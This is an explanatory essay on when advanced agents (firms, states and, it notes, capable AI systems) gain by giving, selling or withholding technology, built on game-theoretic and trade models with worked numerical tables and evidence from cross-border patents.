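# Conditional and unconditional transfer of technology among advanced agents

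## What it means to give technology with or without conditions

Technology here means knowledge of how to make or do something, and a transfer passes it from one agent to another. For example, a firm may license a process to a competitor, a state may share a reactor design with an ally, or a laboratory may publish a method for anyone to use. The giver is the agent that has the technology and the recipient is the agent that would get it, whether or not the recipient pays. In an unconditional transfer, the giver hands over the technology without requiring the recipient to provide or do anything. In a conditional transfer, the giver hands it over only if the recipient provides something, such as money, other technology or a promise to act in a certain way. The giver can also keep the technology to itself.

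Whether the giver does better with or without conditions depends on what happens to the giver afterwards, what the recipient can offer, and whether either side has reason to believe the other. Economists have studied this problem for inventions and trade, and political scientists for favours between states. Both use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

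### How technology differs from ordinary goods

Someone who gives away the design of a truck still has the design, unlike someone who gives away the truck itself. Most of what is unusual about technology transfer follows from this difference. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one agent's use of it precludes another's, and non-rival if one agent's use in no way limits another's. It is excludable if the owner can prevent others from using it. Trucks are rival and excludable, while basic research is usually neither. Technology is non-rival and partially excludable, a combination central to the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*).

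Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. The same would be true if somebody else owned the second factory, so a transfer can greatly increase the recipient's output without reducing what the giver is able to produce.

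Copying technology is not always cheap, though. Romer contrasted a design, which costs almost nothing to photocopy, with a skill such as the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to the second person as to the first. Much know-how combines the two, so a recipient that gets the blueprints may still need the giver's engineers for a year.

Excludability depends partly on law and partly on the technology itself (encryption can protect a program where copyright does not). It also tends to weaken as information spreads. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that without legal protection any single buyer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Using the information productively reveals at least part of it, and staff who change employers take it with them. Information is also hard to sell in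 the first place, because buyers cannot value an idea without seeing it and need not pay once they have seen it.

A giver cannot repossess a technology the way a lender can repossess a truck. A giver that regrets a transfer can stop supplying parts, updates or advice, and may be able to sue, but the recipient keeps the knowledge. Any condition the recipient must meet after the handover therefore depends on something other than the technology: a court, something the giver holds as security, or the recipient's wish for further dealings.

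### The forms a transfer can take

The simplest way to transfer technology is to give it to one recipient without conditions. Other agents do not get it unless the recipient passes it on. Releasing the technology to everyone is also unconditional, but the giver can then no longer exclude anyone from using it, and so cannot charge for it later.

In a swap, the recipient gives technology in return. When two sides swap know-how, each keeps what it shared, unlike in a barter of goods, so both end up with both technologies. In a sale, the recipient gives money or something else of value.

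The last form makes the transfer conditional on the recipient's conduct. For example, the recipient gets a reactor design if it accepts inspections, or a vaccine process if it promises not to re-export it. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* similarly describes the exercise of power as an exchange of needed resources for compliance with the influencer's wishes. The conduct usually comes after the handover, so this form is weakened most by the giver's inability to take know-how back.

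A giver may hope for something back without making it a condition. The political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity, from "Reciprocity in International Relations" (*International Organization*, 1986), helps describe such cases. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when two chip makers trade patent licenses. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, and an agent may treat its partners as a group. For example, researchers may publish their methods because others in the field publish theirs. No single paper is given in exchange for another, and each one is an unconditional transfer. In Keohane's account, this cooperation depends on the group continuing to function successfully, and norms of obligation take the place of the contract in a specific exchange.

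Strict matching of gifts and returns requires the two sides to agree on what counts as equal, which is hard when the same process is worth far more to one holder than to another. Loose matching lets agents take without ever giving. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that whenever the two halves of an exchange happen at different times, the party that moves first risks exploitation. The return can also differ in kind from the gift. Keohane discusses patrons who give their clients more goods than they get back. Social exchange theorists explain this imbalance by the client's political deference, which the patron can later turn into material gains.

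### A test for gift, sale or refusal

Whether a conditional or unconditional transfer makes sense depends on three quantities. Let S be the change in the giver's payoff once the recipient has the technology, excluding any payment. Let K be the cost of handing it over, and V the recipient's gain from having it.

A free gift changes the giver's payoff by S − K, so it pays if S exceeds K. Otherwise the giver needs a payment of at least K − S to come out even. The recipient will pay at most V. A deal is therefore possible only if V is at least K − S, and below that the giver refuses. With K = 1 and V = 10:

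| S | Giver's net result from a free gift | Payment the giver needs (K − S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | none | gift |
| −4 | −5 | 5 | sale at a price between 5 and 10 |
| −12 | −13 | 13 | refusal, since the recipient will pay at most 10 |

A deal requires V ≥ K − S, or equivalently S + V ≥ K, so the two parties' combined payoffs must rise by at least the cost of the handover. The last row does not meet this condition. The recipient gains 10 and the giver loses 13, and no payment between them can make both better off, because a payment only moves part of a gain from one side to the other.

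S can be positive even without payment. In *International Technology Transfer*, Ruffin and Jones modeled a country that gives its superior technology to a trading partner for nothing. A country that gives away goods or purchasing power is usually presumed to lose, but in their model the giver of technology may gain or lose, depending on what the technology makes and how the gift changes the prices at which the two countries trade. They also took it as clear that, leaving aside incentives to innovate, better technology abroad benefits the world as a whole, so side-payments could in principle leave everyone better off. On that reasoning, trade alone should never produce the last row of the table. A refusal requires some further harm, such as the loss of customers to a rival, where buyers outside the deal collect much of the benefit, or the risk that the recipient will use the technology as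 a weapon.

S is the difference between the future with the transfer and the future without it, and it is easy to choose the wrong future without it for comparison. If the recipient would develop the technology by itself next year, S counts only the effect of having it a year earlier, and V shrinks for the same reason. S also includes effects on anything the giver cares about. Suppose the giver in the middle row counts 60 per cent of the recipient's gain as its own. Its S then rises from −4 to 2, which exceeds K, so the transfer becomes a gift instead of a sale.

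The test also assumes that each side knows the other's numbers. In practice, a recipient has reason to understate V and a giver has reason to overstate K − S. A deal within the range can fail because both hold out for better terms.

### When neither side can enforce a swap

The middle row of the table assumes that the payment arrives. Suppose instead that two agents each hold a technology the other lacks, with S = −4, K = 1 and V = 10 for both, and that no court will enforce a swap. If both hand over their technology, each gains 10 from what it receives and loses 5 on what it gives, for a net gain of 5. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it loses 5 and the other gains 10.

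Whatever the other agent does, each agent does better by withholding, because it gets 10 instead of 5 if the other gives and 0 instead of −5 if the other withholds. So both withhold and get 0, though each would have got 5 if both had given. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells. Each robber goes free by confessing if the other stays silent, so both confess and get five years, when they would have got two if both had stayed silent. Mutual withholding is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

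If the effects of the two transfers add up, an unenforced swap is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when K − S is positive but smaller than V. These are the cases where a sale could work but a gift would leave the giver worse off. With S = 3 there is no dilemma, because each agent gains 2 by giving, whatever the other does.

Talking beforehand does not help, because either side can break a promise to cooperate without penalty. Taking turns does not help either, because the second mover still does better by keeping its own technology after receiving the first, and a first mover that foresees this will not give anything. The dilemma can arise even between unselfish agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy constructs it for two saints who care only about feeding starving children, but in different cities. Partners who expect to keep exchanging have more reason to cooperate, since a cheat forfeits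 the later exchanges.

### Threats to withhold, and reputation

In the first row of the table, the giver gains 2 from a free gift, but the recipient would pay up to 10 for the technology. Why would the giver not charge?

Suppose the giver demands 9 and threatens to withhold the technology otherwise. If the recipient believes the threat, it hands over 9 and keeps a gain of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the recipient would get nothing by refusing and a giver that is collecting 9 has no reason to change its strategy. But if the recipient does refuse, the giver gets 0 by withholding and 2 by giving anyway, so it gives. A recipient that reasons backwards from this last step, a method called backward induction, sees that the threat is empty and refuses. Subgame perfection, a refinement of Nash equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the players' strategies to be an equilibrium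 from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

The argument depends on the giver having the last move, which a giver can try to avoid. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling saw that a bargainer can gain by worsening its own options. For example, a general burns the bridges behind the troops, or a firm's owners send a manager with limited powers to negotiate. A giver in the first row could sign a contract to forfeit 3 to a third party if it ever hands the technology over unpaid. Giving in would then yield −1 and withholding 0, so the threat to withhold would become believable. Such commitments work only if they are hard to undo. They are also dangerous when both sides make them. If the recipient has meanwhile bound itself never to pay, the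 transfer does not happen, and the two sides together lose the 12 that a free gift would have brought them.

Reputation can hold a giver to its conditions, as a contract would. Suppose the giver meets a new recipient every round, and later recipients hear how it treated earlier ones. If it gives in once when a recipient refuses to pay, it gets 2 from that recipient and 2 from every later one, since nobody will pay again. If it withholds the technology, it gets 0 now, but suppose its firmness lets it charge each later recipient 5 on top of the 2. By withholding, the giver therefore loses 2 now and gains 5 in every later round.

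Whether holding firm is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. A gain of 5 in every later round is worth 5δ/(1 − δ) now, which is at least 2 whenever δ is 2/7 or more, so even a rather impatient giver would hold firm with these numbers. A real chance that the dealings will end lowers the effective δ. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists infrequent contact, short horizons and slow news of others' behaviour among the factors that weaken this kind of long-run incentive.

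A known last round is a more serious problem. The giver has no reputation to protect in that round, so it gives in. Firmness in the round before then gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, research on long but finite prisoner's dilemmas, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes, found that a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs is enough to sustain cooperation until near the end. Something similar plausibly holds for threats. A recipient that cannot tell whether S is 3 or −4 cannot tell whether the giver is bluffing, and a giver that would gain from a free gift has reason to keep the recipient uncertain.

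The same tension arises in trade policy. In 1984, Arthur Dunkel, director-general of the GATT, which then oversaw world trade rules, argued that a country gains nothing economically by answering foreign trade barriers with barriers that burden its own economy. Keohane, quoting the lecture, added that it may still be politically prudent for a country to delay removing its barriers if this induces others to open their markets sooner.

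### Who counts as an advanced agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many game theorists think their theory should apply to agents as varied as a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country. An economically rational agent can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and choose the action that serves it best given what the others do. It need not do any of this consciously, since a bee's "choices" may be dispositions that natural selection has built.

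Advanced agents are agents that reason well about their own incentives and those of others. Firms and states sometimes meet this standard. Sufficiently capable AI systems also meet it, as, hypothetically, do extraterrestrial civilisations. The restriction matters because arguments like the one about empty threats assume that the recipient works out what the giver would do after a refusal. Less practised players often don't behave as the theory predicts. In experiments with a series of one-off prisoner's dilemmas against changing opponents, most people begin by cooperating and learn to defect as the rounds go on. An agent that expects others to depart from equilibrium may also have good reason to depart from it.

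Even among agents that all reason well, the best choice can depend on the kind of agent. Two firms can usually write a contract and sue if it is broken. States have no common government, so, as Keohane stressed, their cooperation cannot rest on central enforcement. The case in the middle row of the table may therefore lead to a sale between firms but a stalemate between states, even if S, K and V are the same.

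Some of these agents are also not fully unified. A firm may decide to withhold a process, then lose control of it when an engineer resigns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an AI system that divides control among sub-systems with their own goals may pursue contradictory policies, as a democratic political community can. A partner has less reason to rely on a promise from such an agent, because one part may make the promise and another may have to keep it.

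## When a free gift pays the giver through trade

Trade can make S, the giver's own gain or loss from a transfer before any payment, large enough that the giver benefits from giving the technology away. Suppose the giver buys a good from the recipient, and the gift lets the recipient make that good with less labour. The recipient makes more of the good and its price falls, so the giver can buy more of it with the same amount of its own exports. This gain requires no contract, because it comes through the market price.

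The same mechanism can hurt the giver if the recipient learns to make what the giver sells. A country with several technologies to offer therefore has to choose carefully which to give.

### Comparative advantage and the terms of trade

A country has an absolute advantage in a good if its workers can make it with less labour than workers abroad. It has a comparative advantage in the good where its lead is largest or, if it trails in everything, where it trails least. Comparative advantage determines what countries export. *Comparative and Absolute Advantage* (Jones, 1980) explains that a country may make clothing even though foreign workers are better at it, because its own workers are even further behind at other things. The argument assumes that workers cannot move between countries.

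A country's terms of trade are the amount of imports it gets for each unit of its exports. They improve when its exports become more expensive or its imports become cheaper.

Ruffin and Jones illustrated both ideas with two countries, Home and Foreign, and two goods. Home, the giver, has 100 workers and needs one worker per unit of either good. Foreign has 480 workers and needs six per unit of good 1 and four per unit of good 2. The difference in productivity comes entirely from blueprints, which Home can give away, not from skill or climate.

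People in both countries spend half their income on each good, whatever the prices. A country's utility is U = √(C1·C2), where C1 and C2 are the amounts it consumes (a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares). Doubling both amounts doubles U, so U works as a measure of real income. Without trade, Home puts 50 workers into each industry and consumes 50 units of each good, so its utility is 50. Foreign consumes 40 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2, so its utility is about 49.

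Home is six times as productive as Foreign in good 1 and four times as productive in good 2, so its comparative advantage is in good 1. To make one more unit of good 1, Home gives up one unit of good 2, while Foreign gives up one and a half. Both countries therefore gain if good 1 trades at a price between 1 and 1.5 units of good 2. Home then makes 100 units of good 1 and Foreign makes 120 units of good 2. Since people spend equally on the two goods, the two outputs must have the same total value, so the price of good 1 is 1.2 units of good 2. Home sells 50 units of good 1 for 60 units of good 2, and both countries reach a utility of about 54.8.

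### What Home gets from each gift

Home can keep both technologies, give away either one, or give away both. The table lists consumption of good 1 first, then good 2. Ruffin and Jones published the figures for no transfer and for a gift of good 1's technology, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

| Technology given | Home makes | Foreign makes | Price of good 1, in units of good 2 | Home consumes | Home's utility | Foreign's utility |
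|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of good 1 | 120 of good 2 | 1.2 | 50 and 60 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Good 2 only | 100 of good 1 | 480 of good 2 | 4.8 | 50 and 240 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Good 1 only | 100 of good 2 | 440 of good 1, 10 of good 2 | 0.25 | 200 and 50 | 100 | 120 |
| Both | 50 of each | 240 of each | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 240 |

Giving away good 2's technology doubles Home's utility. Foreign now needs one worker per unit instead of four, so it makes 480 units instead of 120. Home still exports 50 units of good 1 but gets 240 units of good 2 for them instead of 60. Home loses no good 2 industry because it already imported all the good 2 it used. Ruffin and Jones concluded that a gift of this kind always benefits the advanced country in their model.

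The reason Home gains from giving away the technology behind its own exports is less obvious. After the gift, Foreign needs one worker to make a unit of good 1 and still needs four for a unit of good 2. Foreign now has the comparative advantage in good 1 and Home has it in good 2, so the two countries swap industries. Home moves all 100 of its workers into good 2. Foreign could make 480 units of good 1, but that is more than the world would buy at Foreign's cost, so it keeps 40 workers in good 2. Because Foreign makes both goods, its costs set the price, and a unit of good 1 now costs only a quarter of a unit of good 2. Home keeps 50 units of good 2 and trades the other 50 for 200 units of good 1, compared with the 50 units it consumed when it made good 1 itself.

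If Home gives away both technologies, its utility drops to 50, the level it had without any trade. Each country can now make either good at the same relative cost as the other, so neither gains from specialising. Combined utility rises to 290, higher than in any other row, but Foreign gets all of the increase and Home loses the 4.8 it used to gain from trade. *Technology for Sale* (Beladi, Jones and Marjit, 1996) reaches the same conclusion about full transfer. In its model too, technology is the only difference between countries that affects relative prices, so a complete transfer removes the basis for trade. Countries that also differed in land, climate or capital would presumably keep some trade, and the giver would lose less by giving everything away.

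The recipient isn't certain to gain from a gift either. If demand for good 2 is inelastic, meaning that people buy little more of it when its price falls, Foreign's extra output can lower the price so much that Foreign ends up poorer, which economists call immiserizing growth. Beladi and colleagues even allowed for bribes to persuade recipients to adopt a better technology.

### Partial gifts can be worse than complete ones

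Blueprints rarely transfer all at once, and a recipient may master only part of a process. In Ruffin and Jones's example, partial transfer of the technology for good 1 can leave Home worse off, even though full transfer benefits it. Suppose Foreign's labour cost for good 1 falls gradually from 6 to 1, while its cost for good 2 stays at 4. Nothing changes for Home until the cost reaches 4.8, because Foreign still leaves good 1 to Home. Below 4.8, Foreign's potential output caps the price Home can charge. At a cost of 4, the two countries' cost ratios match, trade stops, and Home has fallen from 54.8 to 50. As the cost falls further, trade resumes in the opposite direction and Home recovers, returning to 54.8 at a cost of about 3.3. Home gains from the transfer only below that cost, reaching 100 at a cost of 1.

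So a giver that plans to hand over its best technology but stops halfway may take the loss without the gain from trade. The same applies when a technology leaks out slowly.

Home can also reduce its gain from a gift by giving more. Suppose it gives Foreign the technology for good 2, along with enough know-how to cut Foreign's cost for good 1 from 6 to 1.5. Foreign can now make a unit of good 1 by giving up 1.5 units of good 2, so it will not pay Home more than that. The price Home gets for good 1 falls from 4.8 to 1.5, and its utility falls from 109.5 to about 61. Home is still better off than if it had given nothing, but it has lost most of the gain.

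### When giving away the best technology pays

Home's gain from giving away good 1's technology depends on how far ahead it is in each good. Call its lead in a good A, the number of workers Foreign needs per unit divided by the number Home needs. In the example A1 = 6 and A2 = 4. In the appendix to their paper, Ruffin and Jones derived the condition under which Home gains however large Foreign is:

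A2 > √A1

With their numbers, 4 is greater than √6, or about 2.4, so the condition holds. The condition matters because Home will have to rely on selling good 2 after the gift. If Home's lead in good 2 is nearly as large as its lead in its best industry, it can sell good 2 on excellent terms. If Home has no absolute advantage in good 2, the gift cannot reverse the trade pattern and Home cannot gain.

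When A2 is smaller than √A1, Home still gains as long as Foreign's workforce is less than A2² times Home's. A bigger partner has more demand for Home's exports, so Home earns more from good 1 before the gift and has more to lose by giving it up. If Foreign is so small that Home gains nothing from trade before the gift, Home is certain to benefit, because the gift creates gains from trade.

The two countries' interests conflict over how the gain is divided, because the factor by which Home's utility rises times the factor by which Foreign's rises always equals A2. In the example, Home's utility rises by a factor of 1.83 and Foreign's by 2.19, and the product is 4. If a different relative size gave Home a larger share of the gain, Foreign's share would be smaller.

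The giver can also gain when there are more than two goods. In *The technology transfer paradox*, Jones and Ruffin (2008) considered a country that is ahead in all of a finite number of goods and gives away its technology for the strongest one, or has it stolen. They proved that if spending on each good is equal, there are always some relative country sizes at which the leader gains. The actual sizes may fall outside that range, so the proof does not show that the leader usually gains.

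### Samuelson's case that a partner's progress can hurt

In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), the economist Paul Samuelson used the same kind of model to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. He disputed the claim that a rich country's winners from free trade always gain more than its losers lose. He considered technical progress in China, whether through imitation or China's own inventions. Such progress affects prices in the same way as a gift of technology.

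In the example, the United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Free trade doubles American real income per head from 0.5 to 1. If Chinese productivity in good 2 then quadruples, American income doubles again, because Americans import good 2. The gift of technology for good 2 in Ruffin and Jones has the same effect.

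Suppose instead that Chinese productivity rises in good 1, from 0.05 to 0.8. Both countries can now make four units of good 1 for each unit of good 2 they give up, so trade stops and American income per head falls back to 0.5. Samuelson stressed that this loss lasts as long as the new technologies apply and does not come from temporary unemployment.

The two results are compatible because Samuelson's example ends at the point that is worst for the leader. At a Chinese productivity of 0.8, the two countries' cost ratios match, as they do at a cost of 4 in Ruffin and Jones's example. If Chinese productivity rose further to the American level of 2, trade would resume in the other direction and American income per head would recover to about 0.79.

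That would still be less than the original 1, so the timing is only part of the explanation. The American lead is 40-fold in good 1 but only 2.5-fold in good 2, short of the 6.3-fold lead that Ruffin and Jones's condition requires. China also has ten times as many workers as America, while the limit for an American gain would be 2.5², or 6.25 times. Samuelson's America therefore lacks the strong second industry that Ruffin and Jones's Home has.

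A country can also lose when trade continues. In an appendix, Samuelson added a third good that both countries make at first. When Chinese productivity in that good doubles, the United States stops making it and imports all of it. Trade increases, but American real income falls by 20.6 per cent.

A leader in this position wants its partner to improve in some industries but not others. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) found that a country has an incentive to influence where foreigners direct their innovation, even if private innovation is already efficient. Exports can themselves spread know-how, and *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024) concluded that export policy should favour foreign learning when the exporter benefits from a more productive partner.

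### What changes with more than two countries

Samuelson thought the two-country results would essentially carry over to many countries. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested this in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* with a model of 75 economies and 19 manufacturing sectors. They simulated two ways for China to become 14 per cent more productive on average. Every sector improved at the same rate in the balanced version, while China's weakest sectors caught up fastest in the unbalanced version, the pattern Samuelson warned about.

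The other 74 countries gained an average of 0.42 per cent in real consumption from unbalanced growth, and only 0.01 per cent from balanced growth. The United States and most other rich countries also did better when China caught up in its weak sectors, even though this made China's technology more similar to theirs.

This happens because a country buys from many suppliers, so the effect on an importer depends on how China compares with a weighted average of all of them. China was already good at making clothing, as many other countries are. It was weak in office and computing machinery, which few countries make well, so its progress there added to the supply of something scarce.

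This is fairly strong evidence against treating Samuelson's loss as the normal case, although it comes from a simulation and the gains are small. It also doesn't rule out losses for some countries. When di Giovanni and colleagues compared the actual world with one in which China did not trade, nine countries were worse off with China trading, Honduras most of all. Ruffin and Jones noted a related limit to their model. If the giver and the recipient sell the same goods to third countries, even a uniform improvement in the recipient's technology lowers the price of the giver's exports.

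### Workers, enemies and inventors

Home gains from giving away good 1's technology only because its workers can change industry. The gift lowers the price of good 1 from 1.2 to 0.25. If all 100 workers had to keep making it, Home's utility would fall from 54.8 to 25 instead of rising to 100. In this example, about 40 of them have to move for Home to break even. Even then, those who move almost double their real income, while those who stay lose more than half of theirs.

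The winners could compensate the losers, but Samuelson doubted that this should satisfy anyone without evidence that such payments happen. A gift of good 2's technology avoids this problem in this model because every Home worker keeps the same job. That makes it the safer gift for a country whose workers cannot easily retrain.

The model also assumes that Home cares only about its own consumption and has nothing to fear from Foreign. Ruffin and Jones acknowledged that a country might mind falling in the international income ranking even as it got richer. In their example, the two countries start with equal incomes, and a gift of good 1's technology puts Foreign ahead by 120 to 100. Fear of attack is a more serious objection. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) found that a leading country might refuse to share a general-purpose technology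 when countries may fight over what they produce.

Trade may make the recipient friendlier, though. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2024) studies China's entry into the world economy and the fall in the cost of air travel, and finds that countries move closer politically to partners on which they have become more economically dependent. If that holds for recipients, a gift that increases trade gives Foreign a reason to stay on good terms with Home. Giving away everything would have the opposite effect, because Foreign would no longer need Home's goods.

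The assumption about invention is harder to defend. Home's technologies already exist in the model, so giving them away cannot discourage anyone from inventing more. Home as a whole benefits from cheaper imports, while the firm that owns the technology gets nothing for it. A government might therefore want to give away a technology that its owner would never have developed on those terms. *TRIPS, Trade, and Growth* (Taylor, 1994) found that, in a model where growth depends on research, failing to protect foreign inventions with patents reduces research and growth worldwide.

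Withholding technology can discourage research too. Ma, Wang and Zhu estimated a model of trade and innovation from data on trade and patent citations, then applied it to American export controls on China. They found that the controls slow technical progress in both countries, with less knowledge flowing into China and less research and development in the United States.

### Why a sale can still beat a gift

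Ruffin and Jones pointed out that Home would gain even more from sharing good 2's technology if Foreign paid for it. But Home gains 54.8 by giving the technology away, so a threat to withhold it would not be credible unless Home had bound itself to carry it out.

Home is in a stronger position with good 1. Once it has given away good 2's technology, its utility is 109.5, and giving away good 1's as well would reduce this to 50. Its threat to withhold good 1's technology is therefore believable, and it needs at least 59.5 in utility in return for sharing it. Foreign would gain 130.5, so both can benefit from a deal. If Foreign gives Home 80 units of each good, for example, Home's utility is 130 and Foreign's is 160, both higher than under any free gift that Home would be willing to make. Acharyya and Marjit (2023), in *Why trade when you can transfer the technology*, proved more generally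 that two countries can both gain more from transferring technology for a fee than from trading goods, depending on the size of their absolute and comparative advantages.

Home therefore does best in this example by giving away the technology for the good it buys and charging for the technology for the good it sells. It cannot count on Foreign paying the fee to keep trading, because once Foreign can make both goods as cheaply as Home, it loses nothing if Home stops trading with it.

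## When a gift arms a rival

A recipient that no longer needs the giver's goods may also be strong enough to take them by force. Models of trade omit this danger because they assume each country keeps whatever it makes or buys. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the technology that helps a country produce consumer goods also helps it produce weapons, so a gift makes the recipient both richer and better armed.

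### Guns and butter

Economists call this a guns-versus-butter model because each country divides its resources between arms and consumption. The leader and the laggard have the same number of workers, but the leader's are more productive. In the first stage, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept it. In the second, both countries simultaneously choose how to divide their resources between guns and butter.

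The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A country that doubles its productivity can make twice as much butter or twice as many guns with the same number of workers.

After both countries have armed, peace holds with probability σ, the degree of output security. In peace, each country eats its own butter and the guns are worthless. Otherwise there is a conflict, all the butter goes into a common pool, and the countries divide it in proportion to their guns. A country with 30 of the 40 guns gets three quarters of the pool. If X is butter and G is guns, the leader's expected payoff is

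U₁ = σX₁ + (1 − σ) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

If peace is certain (σ = 1), neither country arms, and the leader doesn't care whether the laggard gets the technology, because the model leaves out trade and the leader gains nothing from a more productive partner. The leader has a reason to refuse the transfer only if conflict is possible.

When conflict is possible, improving the laggard's technology affects the leader in two ways. The direct effect is a gain, because if each side's number of guns is held fixed, the laggard makes more butter and the leader can expect to take some of it. The strategic effect is a loss, because the laggard also makes more guns, which reduces the leader's share of the pool and uses up resources that could have gone into butter.

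### When the leader refuses

Suppose conflict is certain (σ = 0). The leader has resources of 100, counting its workers and their productivity, and the laggard has h. If both have enough resources, each country puts a quarter of the combined total, (100 + h)/4, into guns, and they split the pool equally.

A laggard with less than a third of the leader's resources can't afford that many guns. It puts everything it has into guns and lives on what it seizes. The leader's best reply is to make √(h² + 100h) − h guns, which gives it a share of 1 − √(h/(100 + h)) of a pool that consists entirely of its own butter. Multiplying the two gives the leader's payoff:

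100 + 2h − 2√(h² + 100h)

After a full transfer, both countries have 100. Each makes 50 guns and 50 units of butter and ends up with a payoff of 50. The leader therefore refuses the transfer if it already gets more than 50, which is true when h is below 12.5. The table shows the payoffs without a transfer.

| Laggard's resources (h) | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Does the leader share? |
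|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 5 | 64.2 | 17.9 | no |
| 10 | 23.2 | 10 | 53.7 | 23.2 | no |
| 20 | 29.0 | 20 | 42.0 | 29.0 | yes |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | yes |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | yes |

Both effects are large at h = 10. If the laggard got the technology and neither country changed its guns, the leader's payoff would rise from 53.7 to 116.5. But both countries then rearm up to 50 guns, which reduces the leader's payoff to 50, 3.7 less than it started with.

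The leader shares with the stronger laggards and not with the weak ones because a laggard with 20 already does the leader a lot of harm while contributing no butter. A transfer makes that laggard rich enough to produce some. When the laggard has only 5, the leader still has most of its output to lose.

The refusal at h = 10 is wasteful, since the transfer would raise the two countries' combined payoff from 76.8 to 100. The laggard would gain 26.8, far more than the leader would lose, but it would have trouble paying for the technology. No court can enforce a promise to pay after the conflict, and paying in resources before arming doesn't help much. If the laggard hands over 30 of its 100, the leader has 130 and the laggard 70, but each still makes 50 guns and ends up with 50. The leader starts to gain only when the laggard gives up more than half its resources and can no longer match the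 leader's guns.

### The low-technology trap

As with trade, a partial transfer can be worse for the giver than a complete one. The example so far has assumed that the laggard absorbs the whole technology. Suppose instead that it can reach only 60 per cent of the leader's productivity, because it lacks engineers or suitable factories. After the transfer it has 60, and the leader gets 40 instead of 50. The leader now refuses whenever h is below 22.5. If the laggard can reach no more than a third of the leader's productivity, the leader never shares, because the laggard would spend everything it gained on guns.

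Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap. The leader refuses to transfer technology to the countries furthest behind, which keeps them behind. Poor absorption makes this worse, and the countries with the worst technology often also have the fewest people able to use better technology.

If the probability of peace rises to one half, the threshold below which the leader refuses a full transfer falls from 12.5 to about 5. The leader now shares with a laggard at 10, whose payoff rises from 23.2 to 75. A laggard at 4 is still below the threshold, and its payoff falls from 16.4 to 12.4 because it lives by seizing butter and now has fewer chances to do so. Camacho and colleagues suggest that this could explain why backward economies sometimes resist reforms that would improve common security.

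The kind of technology also matters. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, the 2022 version of the same research, also considered technology that improves only the production of butter. The laggard then has more to lose by moving workers into guns, so it arms less and the leader always gains. In this case the laggard, rather than the leader, may refuse the transfer, because the leader arms more heavily to capture the larger pool. If the technology improves only the production of guns, the leader always loses.

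The exact thresholds depend on the assumption that each extra worker adds the same amount of butter. Camacho and colleagues also solved a version with diminishing returns, in which every laggard makes some butter. The leader still refuses when the gap is large, and if returns diminish strongly enough, it can refuse however small the gap is. The model is therefore better evidence that a leader may have reason to refuse than evidence about which gaps justify refusal.

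### Evidence from patents

Camacho and colleagues tested the theory on patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018. Nobody can observe σ, so they used sanctions between two countries as a sign of possible conflict. They classed the half of countries with the most patents as leaders and the rest as laggards. They measured the technological gap by the difference between two countries' patent counts, and the laggard's capacity to absorb technology by its own count. Their statistical model controlled for trade agreements, anything specific to one country in a given year, and lasting features of each pair of countries.

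Sanctions alone had no clear effect on patent flows. Between leaders and laggards under sanctions, however, the estimates imply about 6 per cent fewer patents when the gap doubles and about 17 per cent more when the laggard's capacity doubles. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, and they mostly hold under other definitions of leaders and other measures of sanctions. When Camacho and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries, the effect of capacity was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

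This is modest support. The data don't separate dual-use technology from the rest, and a patent abroad is only a proxy for a transfer. Firms also have their own reasons to file fewer patents in a hostile country, such as lower expected sales. The gap and the capacity measure both come from patent counts, and the estimate for the gap depends heavily on including the capacity measure. Without it, doubling the gap goes with less than 1 per cent fewer patents. Better measures of conflict had too few usable observations, with only 75 for strategic rivalries and fewer than 30 for militarised disputes.

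Technology can also flow less between hostile countries even when no government has refused to share it. The working paper *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds that royalty payments fall more steeply with political distance than trade in goods does, especially where the enforcement of intellectual property is weak. In its model, political risk makes licensees more likely to breach their contracts, so firms charge more and fewer licensees adopt the technology.

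### Do states care about gains or about gaps?

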